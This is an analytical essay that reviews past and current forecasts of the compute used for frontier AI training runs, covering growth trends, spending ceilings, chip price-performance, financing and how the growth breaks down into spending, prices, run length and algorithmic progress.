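In 2022 forecasters used the dataset of Sevilla and colleagues to project the largest training run decades ahead. They simulated 10,000 possible paths with this formula:

C(t) = C(2022) × e^(g × t), where g = g_fast^w × g_slow^(1−w)

In the formula, t is the number of years since 2022 and g is a growth rate. The fast rate, g_fast, is fitted to models since 2010 and means a doubling about every six months. The slow rate, g_slow, is close to Moore's law, a doubling about every 20 months. The weight w starts at 1, so only the fast rate applies, and falls to around a half by a "reversion date", when growth drops back toward the older pace. Each simulated path used a random resample of the models and a randomly drawn reversion date, mostly about eight years away or later.

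The median projection for 2025 was 7.9×10²⁵ FLOP, with a 95 percent interval of 2.1×10²⁵ to 1.4×10²⁶. Training Grok 4 used roughly 5×10²⁶ FLOP, more than six times the median and 3.6 times the upper bound. Even if the estimate for Grok 4 were three times too high, the true figure would still be above the interval.

The simulation started from the level of the largest models, not the average one. Its median for 2025 was 7.9×10²⁵ FLOP. Doubling every six months for three years multiplies compute by 64, so the starting level was about 1.2×10²⁴ FLOP. That is close to 10²⁴, where the paper's fitted line for record-setting models ended in early 2022. The line for all models ended at 6×10²², and starting there would have given about 4×10²⁴ for 2025, roughly 1/130 of Grok 4's training compute.

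The simulation started at the level of the largest models but took its growth rate from all models. This is hard to justify in principle, because the paper had found slower growth among the largest models, but it made the projection more accurate. With the slower rate, a doubling every ten months, the same starting point gives only 1.5×10²⁵ FLOP for 2025, about 33 times less than Grok 4. Sevilla and colleagues had warned that the apparent slowdown among large models might be noise, and that a trend line through record-setting models depends heavily on outliers.

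The grading date explains part of the miss. If "2025" means January 1, the largest known model was Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Epoch AI lists at 5×10²⁵ FLOP, inside the interval and a little below the median. Seven weeks later xAI released Grok-3, at 4.6×10²⁶, and the projection went from slightly too high to almost six times too low. The median projection doubled by July, to 1.6×10²⁶, which is a fairer comparison for Grok 4 but still only about a third of its actual compute.

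The remaining factor of three comes from faster growth than a six-month doubling time implies. The largest run grew from 1.2×10²⁴ FLOP at the start of 2022 to Grok 4 in mid-2025, or about 5.6x a year rather than 4x. The assumed slowdown probably made little difference this early.

The interval was too narrow, particularly at the top. It extended a factor of 3.7 below the median but only 1.7 above it. The forecast included uncertainty in the two growth rates and in the reversion date, and a reversion can only slow growth. The formula has no term for a single company building a cluster far larger than anyone else's, and it treats the starting level as exact. The size of the largest training run rises in jumps, so an interval around a smooth trend must be wide enough to include them even when the trend is right.

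The forecasters called their numbers projections rather than predictions. On that reading, the miss shows that growth was faster than they assumed, but it doesn't test their own best guess. The longer-range projections may prove more accurate. The median for 2030 is 4.7×10²⁸ FLOP, and the lower bound is 5×10²⁶, which Grok 4 nearly reached five years early. Reaching the median by January 2030 would take growth of about 2.7x a year from Grok 4's release, much slower than in the years before it.

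### Four to five times a year

In May 2024 Epoch AI recommended 4–5x a year as the baseline for forecasting growth in training compute, before any adjustment for bottlenecks or speed-ups. Growth had been in or near that range for several subsets of models, including recent frontier models and the top models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Epoch AI expected this rate to hold in the near future.

To support the figure, the paper extended the trend from GPT-3, which used 3×10²³ FLOP in May 2020, to the release dates of later models. Growth of 4x a year gives 4×10²⁵ FLOP by December 2023, and growth of 5x gives 8×10²⁵. Gemini Ultra, released that month, used an estimated 5×10²⁵. This match is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be, because the growth rates came from data that included the models they were supposed to predict. The result also depends on starting from GPT-3. Growth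 of 4x a year from AlphaGo Zero in late 2017 would have given about 10²⁷ FLOP for December 2023, some twenty times the estimate for Gemini Ultra.

A proper backtest uses only what forecasters could have known at the time. Epoch AI also fitted trends to only the models released up to June 2020, which gave growth of 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x for frontier models. Extended from GPT-3 to December 2023, those rates give about 2×10²⁵ and 3×10²⁶ FLOP. The actual figure fell between these two estimates, which differ by a factor of fifteen. A forecaster in 2020 would have had no good way to choose a rate of 4–5x a year.

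The forecast was accurate for the first year or so after publication, which was a better test. Growth of 4–5x a year from Gemini Ultra's training compute gives 4.5×10²⁶ to 6.5×10²⁶ FLOP by July 2025. Grok 4, at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP, is inside that range.

The known record hasn't changed since then. Epoch AI's summary from September 2026 still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run. It also estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of 4x to 6x. At 5x a year, the largest run should reach about 5×10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026, and at 4x about 3.6×10²⁷. These projections are seven to ten times larger than the known record. None of the ten analyses that Epoch AI's *Data Insights* lists from September 18 to December 3, 2026 reports a larger run. Slow data entry can't explain the gap, because Epoch AI aims to add major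 models within two weeks of release.

The summary's growth rate can be 5x a year even though the record for the largest training run is seventeen months old, because the regression uses only models that have a compute estimate. A month in which nobody announces a larger run therefore adds no point that would pull the fitted line down. From GPT-3 to December 2026, the record grew only 3.1x a year.

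Seventeen months without a new largest training run isn't unusual by itself. Fourteen months separated Gemini Ultra from Grok-3, and the largest run grew by only 50% in the 31 months between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3. Forecasters who said in early 2021 that the growth was over would have been wrong within a few years. But this time forecasters also have direct evidence that one leading developer chose a smaller run.

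### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

Before GPT-5, OpenAI raised training compute about a hundredfold with each full generation of GPT. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from the news publication Transformer, estimated that GPT-5 would have needed around 10²⁷ FLOP to continue that pattern. But GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably used less compute than GPT-4.5, which came out that February.

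Epoch AI explained this by a shift from pre-training to post-training. In pre-training a model learns to predict text, and in post-training the developer improves it for particular tasks, for instance by rewarding it for solving problems correctly. Developers used to use about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. In late 2024 they found that post-training a model to reason at length could cut the pre-training it needed roughly tenfold without reducing performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer who had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get an equally good model by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training. These figures are rough and depend on the benchmark.

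The saving explains why OpenAI could use less compute, but not why it didn't apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 to get a still better model. Epoch AI attributes this to a lack of time. Reasoning training takes many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model, and it needs problems and data that OpenAI would have had to prepare. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were ahead at coding. So OpenAI probably did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model and released that.

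GPT-4.5 was also awkward to build and sell. No single cluster had enough compute to train it, so OpenAI had to link several, according to an OpenAI system architect quoted in *GPT 4.5*, a page on Glenn Lockwood's website. OpenAI charged 15 times as much for input to GPT-4.5 as for input to GPT-4o, an earlier model, and 10 times as much for output.

Chips were scarce as well. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 graphics chips at the start of 2025, and that a 10²⁷ FLOP run would take at least 200,000 of them. OpenAI also needed its chips to serve users and run experiments, and Josh You called the idea of tying up around half of them for three months "pretty irresponsible".

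All of this concerns the final training run. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development, which includes experiments, was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Forecasts of the largest run and of a company's total compute can therefore diverge, at least for a while.

Epoch AI expected the divergence to be brief. By one estimate, developers were increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training would grow from 1 percent of pre-training compute to match it in eight months, and further increases would then be expensive. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. Josh You thought the first pre-training run of 10²⁷ FLOP wouldn't come until 2027. In March 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was training its next model at one of its new data centers,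 the first site in Abilene, Texas. *GPT 6*, a web page that collects such statements, takes this model to be GPT-6.

Grading the GPT-6 prediction requires knowing GPT-4.5's training compute, and estimates of it differ. Epoch AI's list of large models gives 6.4×10²⁵ FLOP, inferred from benchmark scores. The newsletter on GPT-5 estimated that GPT-4.5 cost only slightly less than Grok 4, using $200 million as an illustrative figure. At Grok 4's price per operation, that buys about 2×10²⁶ FLOP, three times the benchmark estimate. GPT-6 would easily meet the prediction under the lower estimate but might not under the higher one.

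### A pause or a gap in the record

The GPT-5 episode shows that a real pause is possible. But developers could also have trained larger models without outsiders knowing, because the leading companies disclose so little. Stanford HAI, which publishes the AI Index, and the United Nations University both report that independent estimates of training compute have kept rising, but those estimates are weakest for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

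xAI may hold the record partly because it is one of the few leading developers whose recent models outsiders can estimate well. If Google had trained a model twice the size of Grok 4 and said nothing about it, the known record would be the same.

Hardware no longer rules out a larger run. According to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025), the largest site as of December 2025 could do that many runs in a month. Twenty such runs come to about 4×10²⁶ FLOP, so the site could have finished a 10²⁷ FLOP run in under three months. Lee expected the xAI site Colossus 2 to more than double that capacity by the end of 2026. Even at double the capacity, one site would need about six months, running nothing else, to reach the trend's 5×10²⁷ FLOP, although 8-bit arithmetic could shorten this.

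Spending is more informative than the size of the largest site. Epoch AI reports that compute spending has been growing by 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI. If each company had kept devoting the same share of its compute to its largest run, and compute per dollar had not improved, that run would have grown five- to sevenfold in the seventeen months since Grok 4. For the largest run to have stayed the same size, its share of compute must have fallen by at least the same factor. Some fall is plausible, since developers need far more chips than before for users, experiments and post-training, but a fall of that size at every leading company seems unlikely.

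Most plausibly, growth in the size of the largest run slowed in 2025, and larger runs than Grok 4 have since taken place without a public estimate. It is much more doubtful that any of them reached 5×10²⁷ FLOP, given the demands on the biggest sites. Sevilla and colleagues faced a similar problem in 2022 when they tried to explain the slower growth of large models since 2016. They listed a chip shortage, the difficulty of building big clusters, limited budgets and undisclosed models as possible causes, but couldn't tell which were responsible. Growth then sped up again.

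Changes in how developers train models also make the record harder to define. Epoch AI's database records compute for fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) in a separate column. That hardly mattered when such training took 1 percent of the total, but forecasters now need to know which column includes a developer's post-training compute. Developers can also use a large model to write training data for a smaller one. Epoch AI has asked whether the smaller model's total should include the compute used to train the large one. Counting it would raise the figures for some recent models, perhaps by a lot.

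A count of large models would depend less on the single largest training run. By extrapolating its trends, Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027. But a count requires a compute estimate for each model, so secrecy affects it even more.

The 4–5x trend implied a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP around the start of 2026. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) sets a deadline of June 1, 2027 for such a run. The organizers will rely on the developer's own statement or, if there is none, on Epoch AI's estimate, even if it is uncertain. If a company trains such a model and doesn't disclose the compute used, the answer could therefore depend on a guess based on benchmark scores or chip counts.

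## Asking how long spending can keep growing

Training compute has grown faster than it has become cheaper, so the cost of the largest training runs has risen. It can't rise indefinitely, because even the richest company or government has a limited budget. Since 2018 forecasters have used this argument to estimate the latest date at which a compute trend must end:

years left = log₁₀(ceiling ÷ cost today) ÷ (growth in compute − growth in price-performance)

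Both growth rates are in orders of magnitude per year. If compute grows by 1 order of magnitude a year and price-performance by 0.25, cost grows by 0.75, or about 5.6x a year. At that rate, the cost of the largest training run would rise from $10 million to $10 billion in four years.

### Carey's ceilings

In July 2018, Carey applied this argument to OpenAI's trend. He estimated that AlphaGo Zero, the largest run at the time, cost about $10 million, including the experiments that led up to it. The final run alone would have cost $35 million at Google's public rental prices, but Carey guessed that Google's own costs were about a tenth of that. He assumed that compute would keep doubling every 3.5 months and that hardware prices would fall tenfold every 4 to 12 years, a range from AI Impacts. He calculated that the cost of the largest run would then rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.

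Carey set the ceiling for the US government at $200 billion, or 1 percent of GDP, about the share that the Manhattan Project took at its peak. The trend would reach it in five to six years. He set the ceiling for private companies at $20 billion, roughly what Amazon and Google each spent on research and development in a year, which the trend would reach in 3.5 to 4.5 years. Special hardware that made computing a thousand times cheaper would add only three or four years, so he gave the trend about ten years at most. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had recently told a House committee that he expected the trend to continue for another five years with proven hardware. Carey called this bold, because by then the trend would require more than any private company could spend.

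Carey's footnotes mistakenly use 0.97 as the number of tenfold increases in compute per year. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, compute grows tenfold every 0.97 years, which is 1.03 tenfold increases per year. With the correct figure, the trend reaches the government's ceiling in 4.5 to 5.5 years, less than six months sooner than he calculated.

When costs rise very fast, even a large error in the ceiling makes little difference. If the government were willing to pay $2 trillion instead of $200 billion, the trend would last only 1.1 to 1.4 years longer, the time the cost takes to rise tenfold. The error matters more when costs rise more slowly. At 2.4x a year, the rate researchers later measured, a tenfold error moves the end of the trend by 2.6 years, and a $10 million run takes 11 years to reach $200 billion.

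### When a model would cost more than the US economy

Lohn and Musser (2022), in *How Much Longer Can Computing Power Drive Artificial Intelligence Progress?*, repeated the exercise for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. They priced compute at $450 per petaflop/s-day, the cost of renting Google's TPU chips if they always ran at top speed. This price was deliberately low, since chips run slower in practice. The table shows what a model on OpenAI's trend would have cost if prices had stayed the same.

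| Date | Cost of the largest model on the trend |
|---|---|
| End of 2021 | Over $450 million |
| October 2022 | $3.5 billion, the cost of the National Ignition Facility, a fusion laboratory |
| May 2023 | $13.25 billion, the cost of finding the Higgs boson |
| October 2024 | About $450 billion, the Apollo program's yearly share of GDP in today's economy |
| June 2026 | More than US GDP |

Falling compute prices would delay the last date only slightly. It would move to November 2026 if a dollar bought twice as much compute every four years, and to May 2027 if it did so every two years. Errors in the benchmarks also make little difference. Lohn and Musser put Apollo at 2.2 percent of GDP a year, while Carey's figures for NASA give about half a percent. On a 3.4-month doubling trend, that fourfold difference shifts the date by about seven months.

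Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend was "likely to break soon" and might already have done so. They were right. June 2026 has passed, and Grok 4 cost around $500 million, tens of thousands of times less than US GDP. They also expected future progress to depend far more on efficiency than on massive increases in compute, and advised governments to invest in researchers rather than simply outspend their rivals on computing power. This part has held up less well, since the largest known training run grew about 400-fold between early 2022 and Grok 4.

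### The guess about GPT-4

GPT-4 didn't exist yet, so Lohn and Musser defined it as a model with 100 times as many parameters as GPT-3. Using an equation from OpenAI's scaling law research, they calculated that training it would take at least 450,000 petaflop/s-days, or about 3.9×10²⁵ FLOP. That would require 7,600 chips running for a year and cost about $200 million.

Epoch AI's later estimate for the real GPT-4 is 2.1×10²⁵ FLOP, so the guess was too high by less than a factor of two. Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, used almost the same figure and estimated that the hardware was about 24,000 A100 chips. At 40 percent utilization, those chips would have needed a little under three months to do that much computation.

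The guess was close partly by luck, because CSET's equation gave a reasonable compute total for a model with far too little training data for its size. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, 3.9×10²⁵ FLOP would train a model of 17.5 trillion parameters on only about 370 billion tokens, slightly more than GPT-3 was trained on. Researchers later found that developers should use far more text. At 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that Nesov cites from DeepMind's Chinchilla study, a model of that size would need nearly a thousand times the compute that CSET estimated.

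The cost estimate was further off. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that GPT-4's final training run cost $40 million in hardware and electricity. Estimates based on cloud rental prices, which are closer to CSET's method, are about twice as high on average. On that basis, GPT-4 cost around $80 million, and CSET's figure was 2.5 times too high. Most of that error comes from the compute estimate.

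### Eight, twelve or eighteen more years

The 2022 projection of the largest training run also required estimating when fast growth would end. The forecasters redid Carey's calculation using their own trend, a doubling every six months, and got three scenarios.

| Scenario | Time for hardware prices to fall tenfold | Extra years from specialized chips | Fast growth lasts | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
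| Pessimistic | 12 years | Very few | About 8 years | 75% |
| Middle | 7 years | About 3 | About 12 years | 20% |
| Optimistic | 4 years | About 6 | About 18 years | 5% |

All three durations are consistent with a budget that can grow roughly 15,000-fold. This is close to the 20,000-fold gap between Carey's $10 million experiment and his $200 billion ceiling, so the scenarios differ almost entirely in their hardware assumptions.

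Hardware prices matter more here than they did for Carey. When compute doubled every 3.5 months, a tenfold fall in prices in 4 years rather than 12 let the growth last about a year longer. With a six-month doubling time, it lasts about four years longer, before counting specialized chips, because cheaper hardware offsets a larger share of the growth. The weights were the forecasters' best guesses and put three-quarters of the probability on slow hardware progress. The weighted average is a little over nine years, which would end fast growth around 2031.

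Even the pessimistic scenario extends to about 2030, so it is too early to judge the scenarios' accuracy. That judgment will also depend on what counts as fast growth. Until mid-2025, the size of the largest known training run grew faster than the scenarios assumed, but no larger run has become public since.

### What training runs have cost

To test the ceiling argument, forecasters need to know what developers actually pay. The cost of buying a cluster of chips is a poor measure, because the developer can use it again after the run. Cottier and colleagues counted only the value that the hardware lost during training:

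hardware cost of a run ≈ value of the hardware at the start × years of use × 0.32

The 0.32 comes from assuming that price-performance improves by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, which makes older chips worth less. Buying the hardware for GPT-4 cost an estimated $800 million. New hardware at that price would lose about $64 million in value in three months, but GPT-4's chips would have lost less because the A100 was already about two years old. The $40 million estimate also leaves out experiments and salaries. Hardware cost about $90 million over GPT-4's whole development. Across four well-known models, staff accounted for 29 to 49 percent of development costs.

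Cottier and colleagues fitted a trend to 41 models that were among the ten largest when they came out. The cost of a final training run had grown 2.4x a year since 2016, with a 90 percent interval of 2.0x to 2.9x. They projected that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027.

Grok 4's training cost is an early test of the trend. Extending the trend from GPT-4 to July 2025 gives about $310 million, or about $620 million when starting from the higher rental-price estimate. Grok 4's estimated cost of $500 million is between the two. The trend has been more accurate than a forecast by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in April 2024 that developers would probably spend close to a billion dollars on a single run that year. Grok 4, the largest known run, came a year later and cost about half as much.

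The price of the clusters has risen more slowly than training costs, which grew 2.4x a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put the growth in hardware cost for the leading clusters at 1.9x a year from 2019 to 2025, and attributed the gap to longer training runs and rising staff costs. Staff costs can't explain it, because the 2.4x figure excludes them. Longer runs are enough to explain the gap, since run length grew 1.4x a year.

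These costs were far too low for the ceilings to have caused the slowdown that Carey and CSET expected. The 3.4-month trend broke by 2020, when the largest run cost a few million dollars. Even Grok 4 cost only a fortieth of Carey's $20 billion private ceiling, which the trend would have reached by early 2023. Carey had warned that his dates were upper bounds and that growth might stop sooner. He and CSET were right that the trend couldn't last, but a spending ceiling can't tell us how fast compute will grow after the trend breaks. Compute went on growing by 4–5x a year, which is much easier to afford. If costs keep rising 2.4x a year from Grok 4's, a single run will reach $20 billion in late 2029 and $200 billion in 2032.

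### What companies turned out to be willing to spend

The ceilings now look low. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon expects to spend $220 billion on capital investments in 2026. That is more than Carey thought the US government could spend on one AI experiment, although not all of it is for AI. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent over $210 billion in the third quarter. *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) reports that they expect to spend $720–740 billion over the year, nearly three times as much as two years earlier. That is growth of about 1.7x a year. Even the companies underestimated their spending, since their plans in January added up to about $640 billion.

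Carey's argument was about a single experiment, so capital spending doesn't test it directly. These companies are buying data centers to serve customers and train many models over several years. Anthropic, which rents most of its compute, was spending at a rate of close to $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026. That is twice Carey's private ceiling, but Anthropic didn't put all of that money into one model. Companies could evidently raise far more money than forecasters expected in 2018, and they have chosen to put only a small part of it into any one training run.

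The four companies may be getting closer to a real limit on their spending. Fitzgerald calculated that their combined free cash flow, the money left over after capital spending, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year. It was negative in the third quarter for Amazon, Google and Meta. He still thinks the four will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027, since all of them have said spending will rise. If cash flow keeps falling, they will have to borrow more or draw on their reserves.

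### The case for a slowdown after 2028

Nesov redid the ceiling calculation for training clusters, estimating that the leading cluster's computing power was growing about 3.55x a year and its cost 2.35x. OpenAI's site in Abilene would cost $22–28 billion in 2026. At that rate, its successor in 2028 would cost about $140 billion, and the one after that, in 2030, about $770 billion. He thought $140 billion was "borderline plausible" but that nobody would pay $770 billion unless AI had become far more useful by then. Spending has so far matched or exceeded this path. The data center in New Carlisle, for example, cost about $35 billion.

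Once budgets stop growing, compute can grow only as fast as hardware improves, which Nesov put at 1.4x a year. Clusters would grow about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050. He described this as a possibility he couldn't rule out rather than his expectation.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reached a similar date by looking at the whole industry. OpenAI and Anthropic used perhaps 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start with 20 percent and quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples, they will have about 80 percent within five years. They would then have little room left to grow faster than the industry.

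After that, continued growth of 4x a year would require world spending on AI chips and data centers to more than double every year. Epoch AI expected this spending to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, or about 3 percent of US GDP, three times the Manhattan Project share that Carey used. If spending doubled every year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030 and roughly the size of today's US economy in 2032. CSET made the same comparison for a single model, using a faster trend. Epoch AI considers such growth possible only if AI greatly speeds up the economy.

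The time needed to build data centers and chip factories may slow growth sooner. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, from September 2025, assumes that investors want to see returns from one expansion before they pay for the next. A company can rent $30 million of chips almost at once, but a data center costing $3 billion takes one to two years to build, and a $300 billion expansion would need new chip factories, which take four to five years. The analysis also assumes that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year of waiting. On the existing trend, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030. With the longer waits, it would reach that level around 2035.

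Developers have also been making training runs longer, by about 1.4x a year. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* estimates that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, and that developers will reach that limit around 2027. After that, they would need to add chips faster to keep compute growing at the same rate, which would cost more.

OpenAI's own plans also imply a slowdown. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses press reports of the company's spending forecasts to 2030 and finds that its compute would grow at about the old rate until 2028 and more slowly after that. The paper then estimates the effect on the "time horizon" measured by METR, a group that evaluates AI models. The time horizon is the length of software task that AI agents can complete half the time. If the time horizon grows in proportion to compute, agents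 would manage month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. This result assumes that compute, not the labor of human or AI researchers, limits the search for better algorithms. If AI systems can speed up that research without much more compute, the delay could be shorter or not happen at all.

### Replies to the slowdown argument

Several replies to *Slowdown After 2028* discuss how severe the slowdown would be. One commenter estimated growth of about 1.55x a year, since chip production might rise 1.3x a year and chips might improve 1.2x. Nesov accepted roughly this rate, since the largest companies would also get richer over time, and moved the end of the second 2,000-fold increase from 2050 to about 2045. He estimated that eliminating chipmakers' profits could cut the cost of a cluster by at most about 60 percent, which would save less than three years out of 22. Another commenter thought the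 slowdown could be worse, because chipmakers whose sales had stopped growing would also stop increasing their research budgets, and hardware would then improve more slowly.

Epoch AI argues that if yearly spending stayed flat, growth in compute would slow but wouldn't suddenly stop in 2029. Companies would keep adding chips to the ones they had, so the stock of compute would grow for years, and developers could still train new models.

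The argument from lead times hasn't done well so far. OpenAI's compute spending had been growing about 2.2x a year when the analysis came out. Brockman has since testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 spending, Epoch AI reported. Lead times are also less fixed than the argument requires. xAI built the first phase of its Colossus data center in 122 days, and Epoch AI conceded that the true delay might be half as long as it had assumed. One year of faster growth doesn't refute a forecast about the 2030s, but the predicted slowdown should already be visible.

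A more basic objection is that a company's income doesn't limit its spending if others will lend to it. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) tested this on Anthropic, which announced a $50 billion investment in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Investors have since committed nearly that much in debt, with $34.5 billion for Google's TPU chips and about $15.2 billion for five data centers. A separate company, rather than Anthropic, does most of the borrowing. It buys the chips, leases them to Anthropic and repays the lenders with the lease payments.

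Most of the lenders wanted protection in case Anthropic stopped paying, so Broadcom, which supplies the chips, agreed to cover much of the possible loss on $30 billion of the debt. Lenders accepted 5.75 percent interest on most of that $30 billion. They asked for 8.5 percent on the $4.5 billion that Broadcom didn't guarantee and that ranks last for repayment. Google made similar promises about the rent on the data centers. Epoch AI concluded that financing is unlikely to be the main limit on frontier compute in the near term.

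During the period the case study covers, Anthropic's revenue grew from about $9 billion a year at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May 2026. Lenders were betting on such growth, and suppliers with a lot to gain from the sales took on much of the risk. The companies involved hope to finance more than 20 gigawatts of capacity through 2028 in the same way, which would take up to $700 billion for chips alone at the price of the first deal. Whether lenders will provide that much depends on revenue the AI companies haven't earned yet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that companies may cut their investment sharply if the revenue doesn't come. Growth could then slow well before it reached any of the ceilings forecasters have calculated.

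## Splitting compute growth into spending, prices, run length and algorithms

A cut in investment would slow spending on training, but chips would still get cheaper and researchers would still find better methods. Extending a single line can't separate these effects, so some forecasters split the growth into four factors:

growth in effective compute = spending × price-performance × run length × algorithmic progress

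Spending is the price of the cluster, price-performance converts it into computing speed, and run length converts speed into a total number of operations.

The cost of leading clusters has grown about 1.9x a year, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found. Epoch AI puts growth in price-performance at 1.35x and growth in run length at 1.4x:

1.9 × 1.35 × 1.4 ≈ 3.6

Physical compute therefore grows about 3.6x a year. If algorithmic progress adds another 3.0x, effective compute grows about 10.7x a year, the total that Scott Alexander (2026) gives in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a review of Cotra's forecast. (The product is closer to 10.8, but he presumably rounded the factors.)

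In orders of magnitude, the factors add instead of multiplying. Each year, spending contributes 0.28, prices 0.13, run length 0.15 and algorithms 0.48, which is nearly half of the total. If spending stopped growing, effective compute would still grow 5.7x a year, at least until training runs reached their maximum useful length.

A training run that lasts twice as long costs about twice as much, so a forecaster who starts from the cost of a run and then multiplies by run length counts the extra time twice. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that training costs grow 3.5x a year and chip performance per dollar grows 1.49x. Their product is 5.2x, close to the 5x it reports for the training compute of frontier language models, without a separate factor for run length. Epoch AI's 2025 projection of model counts started from the price of the cluster instead and used about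 3x for investment, 1.3x for price-performance and 1.13x for run length, or 4.4x in total. These splits cover different models and years, and it isn't clear which one to extend.

### Chip prices

Much of the disagreement about price-performance comes from the choice of chips and years. AI Impacts estimated a tenfold improvement every 10 to 16 years, using launch prices and theoretical speeds from Wikipedia. It checked this against archived rankings of graphics chips by value from the benchmarking site Passmark. The highest scores appeared and then disappeared, which suggested errors, so AI Impacts tracked the 95th percentile instead. By that measure, value doubled every 3.7 years, which is equivalent to a tenfold improvement every 12 years.

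The much faster long-run rate, tenfold every four years, is based partly on weak data. One of its datasets was a list of prices from Wikipedia. AI Impacts spent about half an hour trying to confirm the list's 2015 figure and couldn't. The figure was also less than a tenth of the current prices AI Impacts had found.

Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price performance* merged two earlier datasets into one of 470 graphics chips released between 2006 and 2021. Price-performance doubled every 2.46 years (95 percent interval 2.24 to 2.72), or improved tenfold every 8.2 years. When Epoch AI kept only the best-value chip of each month, which is closer to what AI Impacts had tracked, a tenfold improvement took 9.8 years, almost within AI Impacts' range.

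Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* measures the performance per dollar of the chips AI companies bought. It weights each chip by the money spent on it and adjusts for number formats, so that an 8-bit operation counts for half as much as a 16-bit one.

| Estimate | Time for a tenfold improvement | Growth per year | Improvement over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, long run | 4 years | 1.78x | 320x |
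| AI Impacts, 2011 to 2017 | 10 to 16 years | 1.15x to 1.26x | 4x to 10x |
| Epoch AI, 470 chips, 2006 to 2021 | 8.2 years | 1.32x | 17x |
| Epoch AI, chips bought 2023 to 2025 | 5.8 years | 1.49x | 54x |

The newest estimate depends heavily on when the data end. Price-performance grew only 6 percent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A forecaster who fitted a line in mid-2024 would have concluded that progress had almost stopped. But a longer comparison supports the higher figure. In constant dollars, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and is about 200 times as fast, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much performance. Over nine years that also works out to 49 percent a year, although the comparison covers only two chips.

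Prices are hard to define too. Epoch AI counts Google's and Amazon's own chips at what those companies pay their manufacturers, but counts Nvidia's chips at a price that includes Nvidia's profit. A shift toward in-house chips would therefore look like technical progress even if the chips were no better.

### Why training runs have a maximum useful length

Suppose a developer wants a finished model by a fixed date. An earlier start gives the run more time, but it also commits the developer to older chips and methods. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g per year, a run of L years that ends on the deadline delivers effective compute in proportion to:

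L × e^(−g × L)

This is largest when L = 1/g. If algorithms improve 3x a year and price-performance improves 1.35x a year, g is ln(3 × 1.35), or about 1.40, so the best run length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

A developer that plans to train for 18 months could instead wait 9.4 months and train for the remaining 8.6, starting with chips and methods that are together about 3.0 times as good. The shorter run would do as much as 26 months of training with the original chips and methods, which is 43 percent more than the planned 18-month run.

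The limit on run length comes mostly from algorithmic progress. If only hardware improved, the best length would be more than three years. If algorithms also improved 2x a year, it would be 12 months, and at 10x a year it would be less than five months. Epoch AI gives a 90 percent interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months for the limit. It expects frontier runs to reach the limit in May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

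The calculation assumes a developer can't upgrade during a run. Epoch AI thinks developers can add new chips partway through with some engineering effort, so it left growth in training budgets out of its main estimate. A developer that could also adopt better methods partway through would have less reason to delay starting a run.

In the worked example, growth in physical compute falls from 3.6x to 2.6x a year once training runs stop getting longer, unless developers buy chips faster. Runs could stop getting longer before they reach the limit, because competition pushes companies to release models often. Runs such as GPT-4's and Grok-3's lasted around 100 days.

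### Measuring progress in algorithms

Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI made the estimate of algorithmic progress that most forecasters used in 2020. According to Cotra's account, which Alexander reproduces, they took six image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019, trained each one until it was as accurate as AlexNet, and recorded how much compute that took. The 2019 model, EfficientNet-B0, needed about 1/44 as much compute as AlexNet. Across the six models, the compute required halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 1.7x a year.

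The method makes models easy to compare because each has to reach the same accuracy on the same task. But by 2019 matching AlexNet was easy, and nobody was trying to do it with less compute. Alexander argues that measured progress is much faster on hard tasks, where researchers still have many improvements to find, so a test based on AlexNet understates progress at the frontier.

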